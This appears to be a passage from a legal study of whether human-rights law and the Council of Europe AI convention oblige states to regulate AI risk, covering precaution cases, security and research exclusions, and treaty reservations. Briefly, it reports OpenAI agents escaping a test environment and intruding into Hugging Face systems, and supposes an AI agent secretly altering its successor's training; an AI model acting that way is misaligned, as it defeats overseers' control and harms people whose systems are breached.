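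Residents near another Swiss plant, Beznau, lost on the same ground in *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), this time by twelve votes to five. The Court added that how best to regulate nuclear power was a policy decision for each state's democratic process.

The reasoning is close to circular, because the residents wanted a court to examine the evidence of danger and the judges required them to prove the danger first. Judge Pettiti, dissenting in the Mühleberg case, asked whether local people had to be irradiated before they could use a legal remedy. But both cases concerned access to a court, not whether Switzerland had done enough to protect lives, so the rulings are weaker authority against precaution than they first appear.

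The Court reached the opposite result in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). In January 2000 a dam burst at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare and released a large quantity of water containing cyanide. A father and son who lived near the plant blamed the pollution for the son's asthma. The Court found no proof that cyanide had made the asthma worse, but it held that Romania had violated Article 8, the right to private and family life, by failing to assess the plant's risks properly and to inform the public. It cited the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. The uncertainty was fairly narrow, because everyone knew that cyanide is poisonous and that the dam had failed, and only the pollution's effect on one family was in question.

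### Climate change

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that weak Swiss climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The Court declined to simply apply its pollution case law to climate change, because the harm from climate change has no single source. It separated four questions of causation: whether emissions change the climate, whether climate change affects human rights, whether a state's conduct harms particular people, and how much responsibility one state bears among many.

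The first question is scientific, and the Court relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. On the third, the Court found it enough that the state had failed to take measures with a real prospect of reducing the harm, without requiring proof that a better policy would have prevented it.

The four women still lost because they did not qualify as victims. They had to show that climate change exposed them personally to an intense effect and that they had a pressing need for individual protection. Without this test, anyone could sue over a general grievance, which the European Convention does not allow. The association could sue for its members, however, and the Court found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Violations of the European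 Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). Switzerland had not quantified its emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The Court left states wide discretion over how to cut emissions but much less over whether to commit themselves to adequate goals.

International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* records that in August 2024 the Swiss government criticised the Court's reading of the Convention, rejected wider rights for associations to sue, and maintained that Swiss policy already met the judgment's requirements.

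### Toxic waste near Naples

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, an area of 90 municipalities and about 2.9 million people in southern Italy. For decades criminal groups, businesses and residents illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there, much of it hazardous. A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988, and it noted rising cancer deaths. Yet the government did not order a systematic mapping of contaminated farmland until December 2013.

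Italy's main defence was that nobody had proved a causal link between the pollution and any applicant's illness. The Court held that the applicants did not have to prove one. They had to face a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life that was also imminent, which normally means close in both place and time. The Court accepted that the risk was imminent because the applicants had lived for years in places that the state had listed as affected, and the pollution had never stopped.

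The Court reasoned that a lack of certainty was no excuse, because one of the most important parts of the duty to protect life is to investigate how serious a risk is. If a government could rely on the lack of evidence, it could use its own failure to investigate as proof that it had no duty. The Court also noted that in 2011 the US Navy had issued precautions to its staff around Naples, although the Navy had only limited information from the Italian authorities.

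The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Italy had violated the right to life (*Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping*, 2025). Italy should have assessed the contamination from widespread dumping, managed the risks it found, studied the effects on health, fought the dumping and informed residents. The judgment became final on 30 April 2025, and the court gave Italy two years from that date to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform.

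This is the furthest the Court has gone on scientific uncertainty and the right to life. But the judges stressed that the "general risk had been known for a long time". The waste released dioxins and heavy metals, which are known carcinogens. Nobody seriously disputed that they could kill, but there was doubt about whom they had harmed and how badly.

### Outside Strasbourg

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted the right to life in General Comment 36, published in 2019. The committee said that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can violate the right even if nobody dies. It also expressly endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage. The committee's general comments carry weight but are not legally binding.

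The committee has been more cautious with actual complaints. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait argued that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee found that Australia had violated their rights to home and family life and to their culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time for Australia to protect them.

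Two advisory opinions on climate change followed in July 2025. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, answering a request from Chile and Colombia, recognised a right to a healthy climate and called for enhanced due diligence from states. A narrow majority also held that the ban on causing irreversible damage to the climate and the environment is a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by treaty.

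In a unanimous answer to the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, held that all states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the precautionary approach helps determine what diligence requires. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies, for example when it licenses fossil-fuel exploration. Advocates of AI regulation could use that point, since private companies build most frontier models. But the court derived the duty from the law on environmental harm, and both courts could rely on decades of IPCC reports.

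### The case for an existing duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. They contend that the principle has become a general principle of international law, because governments have since applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety.

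Next, Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle requires states to act rather than merely permitting them to. They rely on a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, they extend this duty to the right to life, which courts and committees can enforce. States would have to assess the danger and regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of AI development. They would also require developers to prove that a product is safe before selling it.

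Much of the legal authority against the argument's first two steps is cited in its own footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution applied only to the environment. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it, which counts against the proposal about developers. But the argument may not need these steps, because the Strasbourg court reached its result in the Italian waste case mainly through positive obligations.

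The law professor John McGinnis raises a different objection. He thinks AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is not, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective measures. His position is a good answer to the claim that governments should do nothing, but it does little to help them decide how much to spend.

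Foreseeability is the hardest test for the argument. Governments can hardly claim to be unaware of the concern, since Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a risk can worry experts without being ascertainable. In the cyanide and waste cases, the judges knew that the substance was lethal and that people had been near it, whereas experts disagree about whether AI poses any risk of extinction at all.

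The Italian judgment helps only in part. A government cannot rely on ignorance that results from its own failure to investigate, so disagreement about the risk is a reason to investigate it. Imminence is harder to show, because the residents near Naples were breathing the smoke, whereas the AI system that might cause extinction may not exist yet. A case about a smaller catastrophe would be easier to argue. An epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help would be a known kind of harm, and OpenAI's agents have already shown in the Hugging Face intrusion that AI systems can escape a test environment.

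Victim status is a more serious obstacle in Strasbourg. Extinction would affect everyone alike, so no applicant could easily show a special need for protection. Associations could not sue instead, because in the Italian case the Court limited its wider standing rule to climate change and turned the applicant associations away. In the Swiss case it also held that a state's obligations extend to people alive now, although the interests of future generations strengthened the case for judicial review. Perversely, the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any of them to sue. A state can bring a case against another state without a victim, but governments rarely do this even over wars. Even if no one could enforce the duty in Strasbourg, it might still exist, and a national court with looser standing rules could apply it.

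Causation is simpler than it was for climate change in one way. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so a regulator knows which companies to examine. But the link from a company's model to mass death is less certain, because nobody has observed any part of it, while the IPCC could draw on measurements of warming that had already happened.

Applicants must also decide which state to sue. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and neither country is a party to the European Convention. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the Court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other states, and refused to extend the other states' responsibility to the effects of their emissions abroad. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Inter-American Court has taken a broader view since 2017, but the United States has never accepted that court's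 jurisdiction.

Even if an applicant succeeded, judges would leave governments some discretion. In the Swiss case, the Court could be strict about goals partly because nearly every government had already agreed that warming must be limited. Governments have not reached a similar agreement on an acceptable level of risk from AI, so a court would probably follow *Athanassoglou* and let parliaments decide whether to license or pause frontier development.

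The case law therefore supports a narrower duty than the one Druzin and colleagues propose. A government that hosted a frontier developer without any rules, assessment or public information would be in real legal difficulty. A government that funded independent evaluations, published the results and responded to bad ones would probably meet its obligations, even if it allowed every release.

### The advisory opinion that the Court refused

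Nobody can bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights for a breach of the AI convention, because the Court decides complaints only under the European Convention and its protocols. But the Court consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention, so a judge might cite the AI convention's risk duties to explain what protecting life requires. The biomedicine convention is the only technology treaty that the Court can itself interpret. Asta (2022) points out in *The ECtHR's Decision to Dismiss the First Request Submitted Under Article 29* that member states have always refused to give the Court this power over other treaties, including the one on national minorities.

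Article 29 of the biomedicine convention lets a party's government, or the committee responsible for the treaty, ask the Court for an advisory opinion on legal questions of interpretation. The drafters had wanted to let national courts ask too, but dropped the idea after the Court objected in 1995 that it might later have to judge the same dispute under the European Convention.

Nobody used Article 29 until December 2019, when the bioethics committee asked about treating people with serious mental disorders without their consent. The treaty allows this only under "protective conditions" laid down in national law. The committee wanted to know what minimum conditions a state must provide, and whether they also apply when the aim is to protect other people. It was drafting a protocol on the subject at the time, and disability groups and UN experts had strongly opposed the draft.

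In September 2021, the European Court of Human Rights refused to answer the questions put to it in *Request for an advisory opinion under Article 29 of the Convention* (2021). It rejected five governments' argument that it had no jurisdiction over the treaty at all, but held that these questions were outside its competence. It reasoned that the drafters had deliberately left the protective conditions to each state, and that specifying them would be a legislative task for the parties, through protocols. The Court also feared that an answer would constrain it in later cases under the European Convention.

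The Court calls the European Convention a "living instrument" and interprets it in the light of present-day conditions. It declined to read the biomedicine convention in this way and described it as a framework treaty for the parties to develop. A similar approach to the AI convention would leave governments to interpret phrases such as "as appropriate", even if the parties later gave the Court a role.

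Four of the seventeen judges dissented because they thought both questions were admissible. They held that states' ability to add protocols does not prevent a court from interpreting the words states have already agreed on. Asta finds the majority's reasoning unconvincing and suggests that there may be no more requests after this first one.

Patients still had protection after the refusal. The Court observed that every party to the biomedicine convention is also bound by the European Convention, so national safeguards must at least meet the standards in the Court's extensive case law on mental health. No such case law exists yet for frontier AI, and states outside Europe can join the AI convention without accepting the Court's jurisdiction.

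## Exclusions for national security, defence and research

The Council of Europe's four technology treaties differ widely in how much room they leave governments for security and defence. The biomedicine convention does not let a state restrict anyone's rights on national security grounds, while the AI convention lets a state keep an intelligence service's systems out of the treaty without giving a reason. Drafters have four main ways of accommodating security and defence work, which differ in how much a government has to justify.

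The widest exception is the scope exclusion, which puts an activity outside the treaty altogether. A permission not to apply the treaty has a similar effect, but each state decides whether to use it. Under a limitation clause, the treaty still applies, and a state may restrict a right only if the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. The narrowest exception is a ground for refusing co-operation, which lets a state turn down another state's request but leaves its own duties unchanged.

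The AI convention has the two widest exclusions. Article 3(4) excludes defence, and Article 3(2) permits states to leave out national security. Article 9 of Convention 108, Article 11 of Convention 108+ and Article 26 of the biomedicine convention are limitation clauses. The Cybercrime Convention lets states refuse assistance on certain grounds, set out mainly in Articles 25, 27, 29 and 30.

### Data protection for spies

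The usual model for a limitation clause is Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the general principles of Article 11* quote at the start. Under Article 8(2), a state may interfere with private life for reasons such as national security, but only if the interference is in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society".

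Convention 108 follows this model. Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *ETS 108* (1981) lets a state depart from the rules on data quality, sensitive data and individual rights to protect state security, public safety or its monetary interests, or to suppress crime. An intelligence service may therefore refuse to tell a suspected spy what is in his file, but it needs a law that allows the refusal and a reason why secrecy is necessary. "State security" was intended to mean defending the country's sovereignty from threats at home or abroad, including protecting its international relations.

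The 1981 treaty also let states avoid this test. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* confirms that a state could exclude whole categories of files from the treaty, as long as its own data protection law did not yet cover them. A government that had never regulated its intelligence files could therefore exclude all of them without having to show that any particular restriction was necessary.

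The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) no longer lets states exclude data processing for national security. It covers all data processing under a state's jurisdiction except purely personal or household use. Article 11 allows exceptions only to its chapter's rules on data quality, reporting breaches, informing people and individual rights. The chapter's other rules still bind intelligence services, including the duty to examine the likely impact on people's rights before processing begins.

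Article 11(3) allows further exceptions for national security and defence. A state may, for example, restrict the data protection authority's powers to investigate or penalise an intelligence service. But an independent body must still be able to review and supervise the service effectively. CTIVD (2021), which oversees the Dutch intelligence services, insisted that exceptions may never affect the independence or effectiveness of this oversight.

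In *Report on the need for a Guidance note on Art 11*, written at the Council's invitation, Wetzling and Dietrich (2021) call Convention 108+ the only binding data protection agreement that extends to national security and defence. They warn that the treaty will fulfil its potential only if its exceptions do not undermine it. The amended treaty is not yet in force, so Article 9 of the 1981 text still sets the international standard.

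### Medicine without a security exception

The drafters of the biomedicine convention also started from the reasons for restricting rights in Article 8(2) of the European Convention, but kept only public safety, the prevention of crime, public health and the rights of others. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), they left out national security, the country's economic well-being, public order and morals because they did not think it desirable to make people's rights in health care depend on them. The remaining reasons allow a state to isolate a patient with a serious infectious disease or use DNA tests in a criminal investigation.

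The drafters also ruled out war and armed conflict as grounds for exceptions, although a state may take special measures to protect public health in its armed forces. Even for the permitted reasons, Article 26(2) bars restrictions on certain provisions, including Article 13 on the human genome and the articles protecting research participants.

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention would bar an army from editing its soldiers' genes to improve their endurance, because the purpose is not medical. The army could not invoke national security, which is not among the Convention's grounds for restricting rights, or public safety, which is a listed ground but cannot be used to restrict Article 13. It might have a stronger case for making soldiers resistant to a biological weapon, which it could describe as prevention, but it would still have to meet the same Article 13 conditions as a hospital.

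Governments probably found it easy to give up a security exception here because they did not depend on medicine for their security as they did on surveillance. The convention is still a useful precedent because it shows that states will sometimes regulate a technology through a human-rights treaty that has no security exception.

### Refusing to help another state

Article 27(4) of the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention lets a state refuse a request for assistance if it considers the offence political, or if it thinks that helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The article applies when the two states have no assistance treaty or similar arrangement with each other. If they do have one, Article 25(4) generally leaves the grounds for refusal to that arrangement or to the national law of the state receiving the request. For urgent requests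 to preserve data, Article 29 allows refusal on the same political and security grounds and few others.

The drafters wanted states to use these grounds with restraint. Before refusing help, a state should consider postponing it or attaching conditions, and it must give reasons if it refuses. The Council of Europe adds that data protection justifies a refusal only in exceptional cases.

The Cybercrime Convention's offences contain a less visible security exception. A person commits them only by acting "without right", which the drafters understood to exclude conduct, including interception, that a government lawfully authorises, for example to protect national security. A state therefore does not have to criminalise authorised hacking by its own intelligence officers, and no article requires it to show that a particular break-in was necessary. The convention is stricter about when a state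 may refuse to help other states.

### How the security clause lost its conditions

The drafters of the AI convention tried several of these approaches. The January 2023 draft expressly excluded AI systems for national defence, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, an analysis by an academic research group that had obtained the text.

The Council of Europe's working draft of July 2023 had no exclusion for defence or security. Instead, the chair of the negotiating committee proposed a kind of limitation clause at the head of the chapter on principles such as transparency and non-discrimination. The clause allowed exceptions to these principles for security, defence and several other reasons, but only where a state's national law and international obligations already permitted them. It did not apply to the chapter on risk management, so an intelligence service would have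 had to assess the risks of its AI systems like any other public body.

By December 2023 the negotiators had four competing versions of a security clause and a separate proposal to exclude defence. The table compares the versions in that month's draft with the final text.

| Version | What a state may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Not apply the treaty to AI systems that protect "essential" security interests, including through foreign intelligence | "If" the activities are consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions |
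| Option A2 | Much the same as option A | "If" the activities are consistent with international law |
| Option B | Take the measures "that it determines are necessary" for its national security | The measures are consistent with its obligations under international law |
| Option C | Restrict particular provisions where AI is "necessary" to protect essential security interests | "If" the activities are consistent with international law |
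| Final Article 3(2) | Not apply the treaty to activities "related to" protecting its national security interests | "With the understanding that" the activities are consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions |

The final text is closest to option A, but looser. The interests no longer have to be "essential", and an activity need only relate to protecting them. The final text also omits option C's necessity test. However, the negotiators rejected option B, which would have let each state decide what its security required, and they kept the reference to democratic institutions, which only option A contained.

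The change from "if" to "with the understanding that" may matter most. Under option A, an intelligence service that violated human rights would have lost the exemption, so the state would have breached the AI convention as well as the human-rights treaty. Under the final wording, a government can argue that it keeps the exemption and has breached only the human-rights treaty. An opposing lawyer could reply that an understanding written into a treaty must have some legal effect, but the words do not clearly make it a condition.

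The Council of Europe's commentary interprets the clause narrowly, applying the exception "only if and insofar as" an activity relates to protecting national security. The treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. Under the commentary, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a legal basis and, where the state's existing obligations require it, be necessary and proportionate. But the commentary does not bind states, and this necessity test adds nothing to what a state has already accepted elsewhere.

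The United States wanted the Council of Europe treaty to cover national security, and the European side did not. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act excluded only military uses. EU governments insisted on excluding national security too, citing the EU treaties, which leave that responsibility to them. According to Hoxtell, once they had won this exclusion, the Commission received no mandate to include national security in the treaty talks.

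American officials argued that a treaty open to any government needed rules on security. They said such rules would keep countries that violate human rights, such as China, from joining without accepting real limits, and would keep other governments from setting a precedent for using security as an excuse. The United States eventually gave way to the Europeans, who weakened this part of the treaty. Hoxtell's account relies largely on interviews with people involved, and outsiders cannot check it against the states' confidential positions. The Americans also resisted binding rules for private companies, which the Europeans wanted, and so weakened that part of the treaty.

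### Defence and the Statute of 1949

The defence exclusion in Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention takes its wording almost exactly from Article 1(d) of the Council's founding Statute, which puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the Council's scope. Governments signed the Statute in May 1949, a month after twelve states had founded NATO. Two of the Council's founding members, Ireland and Sweden, had stayed out of that alliance.

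The borrowed phrase "matters relating to national defence" is broader than the wording it replaced. The December proposal would have excluded activities concerning AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", which focuses on a system's purpose. The final phrase could also cover an arms manufacturer's research or an army's recruitment software. Unlike the security clause, Article 3(4) does not mention human rights. The Council of Europe adds only that international law still covers the military use of AI.

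The Statute explains the wording, but it probably did not force the drafters to exclude defence completely. The limitation clause of Convention 108+, which is also a Council of Europe treaty, requires independent review of data processing for defence. The Statute would be a strong objection to Council rules on the design of weapons, but a weaker one to a rule that an army must check its recruitment software for discrimination.

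### Whether human-rights law fills the gap

Civil-society groups objected that the AI convention and the EU's AI Act would leave the same gap. Stop Killer Robots' *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* warns of a "huge regulatory gap" if neither sets binding rules for military and national-security AI, though it does not claim that no law would apply. AlgorithmWatch feared the exemption would become a blanket cover for AI uses that violate rights. In SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law calls the treaty "overbroad and fraught with caveats". The article adds that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as a security matter.

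Hoxtell credits these groups with the words about international law and human rights in Article 3(2). Those words reflect the negotiators' main reply, which was that human-rights treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already cover national security. An intelligence service outside the AI convention is therefore still bound by human-rights law.

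In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to private life, partly because a minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception. The Court quoted Article 9 of Convention 108 and its commentary among the relevant law, so a technology treaty that covers security can help judges decide what human rights require of intelligence agencies, more than one that lets states leave security out.

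Individuals have weaker remedies outside Europe. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. An American who suspects that an intelligence service's AI system has wrongly singled him out would have to rely on American courts, where secrecy might prevent him from proving it.

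Existing law is weakest on dangers that nobody has seen yet. A human-rights court usually asks whether the state had a good reason for interfering with somebody's rights, but Article 16 of the AI convention makes states look for risks before anyone is hurt. A state that excludes national security therefore escapes the part of the treaty that existing law is least likely to replace. The Italian waste case shows that a state may have to investigate a danger to life. The authorities in that case had known of the general risk for years, though, and an intelligence service experimenting with a new kind of AI agent might not know of any risk.

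### What counts as research

Article 3(3) exempts "research and development activities regarding artificial intelligence systems not yet made available for use". Unlike the security clause, it applies automatically. It covers commercial development as well as university science, since it applies regardless of who does the research or why.

Two articles still apply to exempt research. Article 13 calls on states to enable supervised environments for testing AI, and Article 25(2) asks them to share relevant information about AI's effects, including risks that arise in research. If a government learned that a laboratory's unreleased model could help someone design a dangerous virus, it might have to tell the other parties, though only "as appropriate".

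The exemption does not apply when "testing or similar activities" could interfere with the rule of law, democracy or anyone's human rights, even if no interference occurs. A company that tests a medical chatbot on invented patients is probably exempt, but one that tests it on real patients who do not know they are talking to a machine is not.

The convention covers only activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so the exemption makes a difference only for research that has this potential but does not involve "testing" or a similar activity. Training is the most obvious example, since a company that copies millions of private messages to train a model may interfere with privacy long before it tests anything. A regulator could argue that training is similar to testing, but the company could reply that it is not.

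The earlier drafts were clearer on this point. Under the July 2023 draft, the research exemption ended whenever anyone tested a system "or otherwise used" it in ways that could interfere with rights. One of the December options would also have ended it for systems designed or developed in such ways, and an alternative proposal would have put research clearly within the treaty. Another option would have exempted any research that complied with national law.

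Civil-society groups wanted duties to apply from the earliest stages of development, because people could otherwise build harmful systems unchecked. Government officials thought prescriptive rules on research would stifle innovation, and that the dangers to rights arise when people use AI. Hoxtell describes this dispute as minor compared with those over companies and national security. The officials' argument holds for a biased hiring tool, which harms nobody until an employer uses it, but not for a model that might escape from the laboratory.

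The Hugging Face intrusion, which began as an OpenAI evaluation, illustrates an ambiguity in Article 3(3). If the convention had applied, a regulator could have argued that testing agents able to break into other people's computers had the potential to interfere with the privacy of anyone whose data were there. OpenAI could have answered that it believed the test environment was closed. Article 3(3) does not specify whether to judge that potential by what the developer believed or by what the system could actually do. The difference matters for speculative risks because the developer may be wrong to believe that a test is safe.

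The research exemption also gives only limited protection to a company that plans to release its system. Once a system becomes available for use, the Council of Europe expects it in principle to comply with the treaty, including in its design and development. A developer that kept no record of its training data because research was exempt could have difficulty complying when it releases the system.

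### A model that never leaves the company

A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Whether the treaty covers such a model depends largely on the meaning of "not yet made available for use", and there are good arguments on both sides.

The company's best argument is that making something available usually means supplying it to someone else. The commentary's list of stages in a system's life supports this, because it groups "supply" with "making the systems available for use" as a single stage, after testing and before deployment. The drafters also knew the EU's AI Act, which treats a system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use, but they did not borrow that phrase. On this reading, a model that stays inside the company is "not yet" available, however many employees rely on it.

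A regulator can answer that the treaty does not mention the public, customers or a market. The equally authentic French text has "rendus disponibles à l'utilisation" and likewise does not specify to whom. If 3,000 of a company's employees use a model every day, it is hard to describe the model as unavailable for use. The word "yet" also suggests a temporary stage before use, not a permanent status for a system already in use.

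The regulator's second argument may be stronger. The exemption covers only research and development "regarding" a system that is not yet available. An engineer who measures a new model's accuracy is doing research regarding that model. A manager who uses the same model to screen job applicants is only using it, so the exemption does not cover the screening, even if nobody outside the company ever sees the model.

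The most difficult case is a company that uses an unreleased model to help build its successor. The work is clearly research on the successor, but it is also everyday use of the older model. A government that treated it as research could exempt the whole process, unless some of it counted as testing that could interfere with rights. A government that treated it as use would have to consider the older model's risks as it would those of a released model. If an AI agent with access to the company's computers could alter the successor's training without anyone noticing, only the second approach would reliably bring that danger under the treaty.

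The second view fits the treaty better. Letting a company avoid the treaty by never selling its most capable model would defeat the treaty's purpose, which is to cover the whole life of an AI system. But a government could adopt the first view in good faith, and no court has the power to correct it. The change from "otherwise used" to "testing or similar activities" supports the first view, because the July wording would have covered any internal use with the potential to interfere with rights.

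Even if the second view prevailed, the duty would remain loose, because a state must "address" the risks from private companies but may choose how. It declares its choice when it signs or joins.

### One model, four users

Suppose a company develops a model that scans millions of messages and flags people who may be planning violence. The company is based in a state that is a party to both the AI convention and the European Convention. An intelligence service, the police and the army all buy the model, while the company's researchers continue to improve it.

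If an intelligence service uses an AI model to search messages for foreign agents, the state may exclude this use from the AI convention under Article 3(2). This holds even if a company's staff operate the model, since the commentary extends the exception to any type of organisation that carries out the work. The service still needs a law that allows it to read the messages, and the surveillance must be necessary and proportionate under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. If Convention 108+ were in force for the state, the service would also have to assess the likely impact on privacy beforehand and accept independent review.

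If the police use an AI model to search messages for a gang planning robberies, this is ordinary law enforcement and the AI convention applies in full. The state must have measures to assess, monitor and document the risks, and anyone the model wrongly flags must have a remedy if the error leads to a violation of human rights. A planned bombing is harder to classify, because it threatens public security, which the treaty covers, and possibly national security, which the state may exclude. A government could pass the case to the intelligence service, and the same search would then fall outside the treaty.

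If an army uses an AI model to find fighters near its positions abroad, Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence automatically excludes that use. The law of armed conflict still applies, and the European Convention on Human Rights may apply too, depending on how much control the army has over the area. If soldiers later use the model to help the police at a football tournament, the exclusion probably no longer applies, because the involvement of soldiers does not by itself make policing a matter of national defence.

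The researchers were exempt at first if they tested the model on invented messages, but not if they used real messages from people who had not agreed to it, because that could interfere with privacy. Once the police had bought the model, it was available for use, so the researchers can no longer rely on Article 3(3) when they work on it. The earlier design and training should in principle also have met the treaty's standards.

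The order of the sales can change the result. If the company had first sold the model only to the army, the research exemption would have ended, but the defence exclusion would probably have covered the researchers' work for the army. The company could then have developed the model for years with no treaty duty to record its tests. When the police later bought it, the state would have had to assess a system whose developer might be unable to show how it had behaved.

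## Reservations, declarations and the number of parties

The exclusions for security, defence and research are part of the AI convention's text, so every party can use them. A state can also change its own obligations under a treaty by making a reservation when it joins. The four Council of Europe treaties have very different rules on reservations.

### The general rule

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation is any statement by which a joining state excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for itself, even if the state calls it a declaration. A state may not make a reservation that the treaty forbids. If the treaty has no rule on reservations, a reservation must still be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, roughly what the treaty as a whole is for. The International Court of Justice devised this compatibility test in its 1951 advisory opinion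 on the Genocide Convention.

Governments can disagree in good faith about what the test rules out. Another government could object to Qatar's reservation on child abuse material under the UN cybercrime convention, for instance, because protecting children is one of that treaty's main aims. Qatar could reply that it accepts the other offences and the rules on sharing evidence. A judge is unlikely to settle the question, because Qatar has also opted out of the paragraph on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

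### When a reservation is invalid

The Vienna rules work best for treaties in which states exchange benefits. If one state refuses to lower a tariff, the others can refuse too. When a state makes a reservation to a human-rights treaty, the people who lose protection live in that state, and other states gain nothing by denying the same right to their own populations. A court that finds such a reservation invalid must also decide whether to treat the state as never having joined, release it only from the provision concerned, or hold it to the whole treaty.

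The European Court of Human Rights held Switzerland to the whole European Convention on Human Rights in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). A police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration, and she complained that the board was not an independent tribunal. Switzerland relied on a declaration it had made on ratification, under which ultimate control by the courts over such decisions was enough. The judges treated the declaration as a reservation, found it too vague and general, and disregarded it. They reasoned that Switzerland clearly considered itself bound by the Convention whether or not the declaration was valid.

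Turkey's case was harder because it insisted that its conditions were essential to its consent. It had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for events on its own territory. That would have barred the claim of Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot who could not reach her land in the part of Cyprus that Turkish troops occupied. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the Court struck out the condition but held Turkey to its acceptance. It found that Turkey must have known such restrictions were of doubtful validity and had taken the risk that they would be declared invalid.

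Critics object that a court cannot bind a state to something it expressly refused. The United States, Britain and France made this objection in the 1990s, after the UN Human Rights Committee took a similar view of its own covenant. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published a guide proposing a compromise: the treaty is presumed to bind the state in full, unless the state intended not to join without its reservation. Under this rule Switzerland would still have lost its case, but Turkey might have won.

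None of the four technology treaties gives a court automatic power to strike out a reservation, so it matters more which reservations they allow.

### Convention 108: no reservations, but exempt files

Article 25 of Convention 108 forbids reservations. States could still declare certain files exempt on joining "or at any later time", according to the Council of Europe's *Automatic processing of Personal Data* (1981). This was more flexible than an ordinary reservation, which a state has to make when it signs or ratifies.

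In 2004, Romania used the option for databases including those that serve national defence (Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad, 2004). People could therefore not rely on the convention to see or correct their details in these databases.

When Azerbaijan ratified the convention in 2010, it declared that it would not apply the convention's rights and obligations in respect of Armenia, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag tot bescherming van personen met betrekking tot de geautomatiseerde verwerking*. The declaration is a reservation under the Vienna definition, and Article 25 of the convention forbids reservations. Armenia objected in 2012, disputing Azerbaijan's account of the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. No court could rule on the declaration, so it stayed on the register.

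Convention 108+ still forbids reservations and no longer lets states exempt files.

### The biomedicine convention: laws already in force

Article 36 of the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention lets a state make a reservation to a particular provision, but only to the extent that a law already in force conflicts with it. The state must briefly describe that law and may not make general reservations.

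Eight of the 31 parties have made reservations, and seven of these concern taking regenerative tissue, such as bone marrow, from people who cannot consent. The convention allows this in exceptional cases, but only if the recipient is the donor's brother or sister. Denmark extended this exception to parents, arguing that otherwise a child might lose a mother or father whom the donation could have saved. France added first cousins, uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces. Türkiye made a reservation because its law bans such donations entirely. It probably did not need one, since the convention permits these donations but does not require them, and lets states give wider protection.

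The eighth state, Armenia, became a party in February 2026. Like Article 14, its law allows sex selection to avoid hereditary disease, but it also allows it for families that already have three children of the same sex. Article 36 would have allowed a reservation for those families. Armenia instead declared that Article 14 would not apply to assisted reproduction there at all, which goes further than the conflict with its law required. Another party could argue that the declaration is invalid where it goes beyond that conflict, but the Council of Europe's treaty register lists no objection.

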